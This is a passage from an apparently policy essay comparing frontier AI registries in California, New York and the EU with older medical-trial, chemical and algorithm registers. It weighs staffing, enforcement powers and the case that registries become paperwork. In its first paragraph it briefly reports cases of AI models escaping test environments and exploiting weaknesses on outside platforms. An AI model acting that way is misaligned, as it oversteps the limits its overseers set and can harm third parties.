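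If ten large developers each sent a summary every quarter, the office would receive 40 a year, plus the incident reports. The governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A single specialist adviser could read all of this and ask good questions, but could not also test ten companies' models. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) records that, before SB 53 passed, a working group that Newsom convened listed the resources needed to monitor incoming reports among the likely difficulties of incident reporting.

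There are also few suitable people. Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both helped write the Carnegie report. Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI. The state has to hire from the same pool as the companies that file with it, and those companies can pay far more.

New York is further behind, since it hired its registry office's first full-time employee only in September. The AI Office in Brussels is much larger, with more than 125 staff by the Commission's count, although they also promote research and the use of AI. Mätzler reports that the office has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. National authorities in the EU, which supervise many high-risk systems, have been slower to prepare. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao, only eight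 of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

An office also needs the power to act on what it reads. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The Commission may have known and kept this confidential, but the public could not tell whether the notifications had given it clear information.

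California's officials have much weaker powers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials who learn of an imminent catastrophe through transparency rules also need legal authority to respond. The November recommendations would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Without it, an official who reads an alarming summary can warn other agencies and press the company for answers, but may have to rely on the company to stop voluntarily.

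### Evidence from older registries

Frontier AI registries are too new to show whether companies comply in the long run, but three older schemes give some idea of what to expect.

| Scheme | What the rules require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials | Registration within 21 days of the first participant's enrolment; results usually within a year of the end of data collection for the main outcome | $10,000 a day under the 2007 law, and loss of federal grants |
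| Notices of new chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Notice at least 90 days before a company makes or imports a new chemical | $25,000 a day under the original 1976 law |
| The UK's register of algorithms in government | A public record of tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public | None |

**Medical trials** show that pressure from outside government can work faster than a fine. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish unregistered trials. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, in the five months around the editors' deadline. The customer checks that McKernon and colleagues propose for AI models would work in much the same way, because a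 developer that did not register would lose something it wanted.

Researchers were much slower to report results, although the law required them to. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 13,327 trials that were probably subject to the law and ended between 2008 and 2012. Sponsors reported results within a year of completion for 13% of the trials, and at any time during the study period for 38%.

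Clearer regulations took effect in 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) then examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and 64% had results reported by the time of the study. The two studies covered different sets of trials, so the clearer rules may not explain the whole improvement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not imposed any fines, so fines cannot explain it. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, over 13 years after Congress passed the law.

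Anyone could find the missing results because the register was public and sponsors had to register trials near the start. DeVito and colleagues could list the trials, work out when each result was due and check whether it had been reported. An AI registry could use the same method if developers had to give notice before training and report test results by a fixed date afterwards. If developers had to register only at release, officials would have no earlier entry they could use to identify overdue results.

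**New chemicals** are a closer match for notice before training, because companies must inform the EPA before manufacture begins. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the scheme in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). Companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979. The EPA used the notices, and its reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the chemicals, or about 11%.

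But the notices contained little evidence about the chemicals' dangers. The law did not generally require companies to test a chemical before giving notice, and only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. The EPA mostly had to estimate a chemical's risks by comparing its structure with those of chemicals it already knew. An AI office that received only a compute figure would similarly have to guess from past models what a new one could do. GAO's figures count only notices that companies sent, so they do not show how many manufacturers failed to send one or whether the threat of fines deterred violations.

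In 2016, Congress turned the duty to notify into something much closer to a licence. A company now has to wait for the EPA's decision on a chemical before making it. The EPA struggled with the extra work, and in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), GAO found that the EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within the required 90 days from 2017 to 2022. A legislature that turns an AI registry into an approval system without adding staff should expect similar delays.

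The EPA's wider list of chemicals also became badly out of date. The 2016 law made companies report which chemicals they still used, and in 2019 the agency reported that only 40,655 of the 86,228 on its list, or 47%, were active in US commerce. The twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose would prevent this in an AI registry, and New York's renewal every two years would at least limit it.

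**Public-sector algorithms** are the least encouraging case. The UK government made its algorithm register compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey were already using AI. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted only 33 records in the register by January 2025. The requirement was government policy, and departments that ignored it faced no fine.

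Publicity may have increased filing a little. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered its use of AI since the rule became compulsory, and departments published a batch of records the following month. The committee then cited the small number of entries when it criticised the government's slow progress. The register had at least let outsiders see that departments were not filing, though this falls far short of discovering a harmful algorithm.

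A similar US exercise produced more entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of 23 federal agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of those 20 had submitted some incomplete or inaccurate data. A government can therefore collect hundreds of entries and still get a misleading picture if nobody checks them.

### The case that registries become paperwork

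This record gives sceptics a strong argument. Companies and departments supply the easy facts and leave out the informative ones. Someone who knew nothing about the algorithms, for example, could have guessed the first entries in China's algorithm registry. Regulators rarely use their largest penalties, and lists fill up with old entries. Politicians can still point to a registry and claim that they have dealt with the problem.

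A registry can also mislead the officials who run it. If nine of ten developers file reassuring summaries, officials may conclude that the frontier is under control, even if the nine did few tests and the tenth is training the most dangerous model. Without the filings, officials would at least know that they lacked information. Guha and colleagues' concern about small developers adds to the sceptics' case, because filing takes up those developers' time even when it produces little useful information.

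McKernon and colleagues reply that registration is often the first step towards enforcing a rule, because a government has to know whom the rule applies to. They point to stricter registries in other fields, such as the US program for dangerous germs and toxins, which keeps a national database of the organisations that handle them. Each organisation must report which substances it holds, who has access to them and how it protects them. Inspectors confirm the information, and the government runs background checks on key people.

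The older registries partly support this reply. Congress could make the EPA's review of new chemicals stricter in 2016 because companies were already sending notices. Journal editors could refuse unregistered trials because researchers had somewhere to register them. In both cases, a simple record made a later rule much easier to introduce. However, Congress took 40 years to strengthen the chemicals law, and even an inexpensive record has little value if the useful rule arrives after the danger it was meant to prevent.

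Governments probably need the record, as supporters argue, but sceptics are right that a record alone often achieves little. A sensible compromise is to put the checks and powers in the same law as the registry, as the EU's AI Act largely does, so that officials can question a suspicious filing without waiting for a second law.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The comparison with medical trials and chemicals is fair on incentives. Like a drug company, a frontier developer knows more about its products than the regulator does and can lose money by reporting bad news. It will probably file its name and address reliably but be much slower to describe a failed safety test.

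Compliance is easier to enforce with so few frontier developers. The FDA has to follow thousands of trials run by companies, hospitals and universities, while an AI office might have to follow ten or fifteen companies. If one missed a deadline, an official could notice the same day. Poor compliance at ClinicalTrials.gov therefore doesn't mean that many frontier developers would fail to file. The program for dangerous germs and toxins may be a better guide to what an AI registry could do, since it combines registration with inspections of each organisation.

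Other differences make AI harder to monitor. A developer can change a model substantially after filing, while a registered chemical keeps the same structure. A trial's written plan says in advance what researchers will measure, but AI developers often do not know in advance which abilities to test for. Outside researchers can check public trial results, but not confidential summaries of AI risk.

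AI models are also replaced much faster. OpenAI released a new version roughly every eight weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, a 90-day review of one version would still be under way when the next came out, though 90 days may be reasonable for a chemical that will stay on the market for decades. If the one-year deadline for trial results applied to AI, officials would receive the tests for a model when it was about six versions old.
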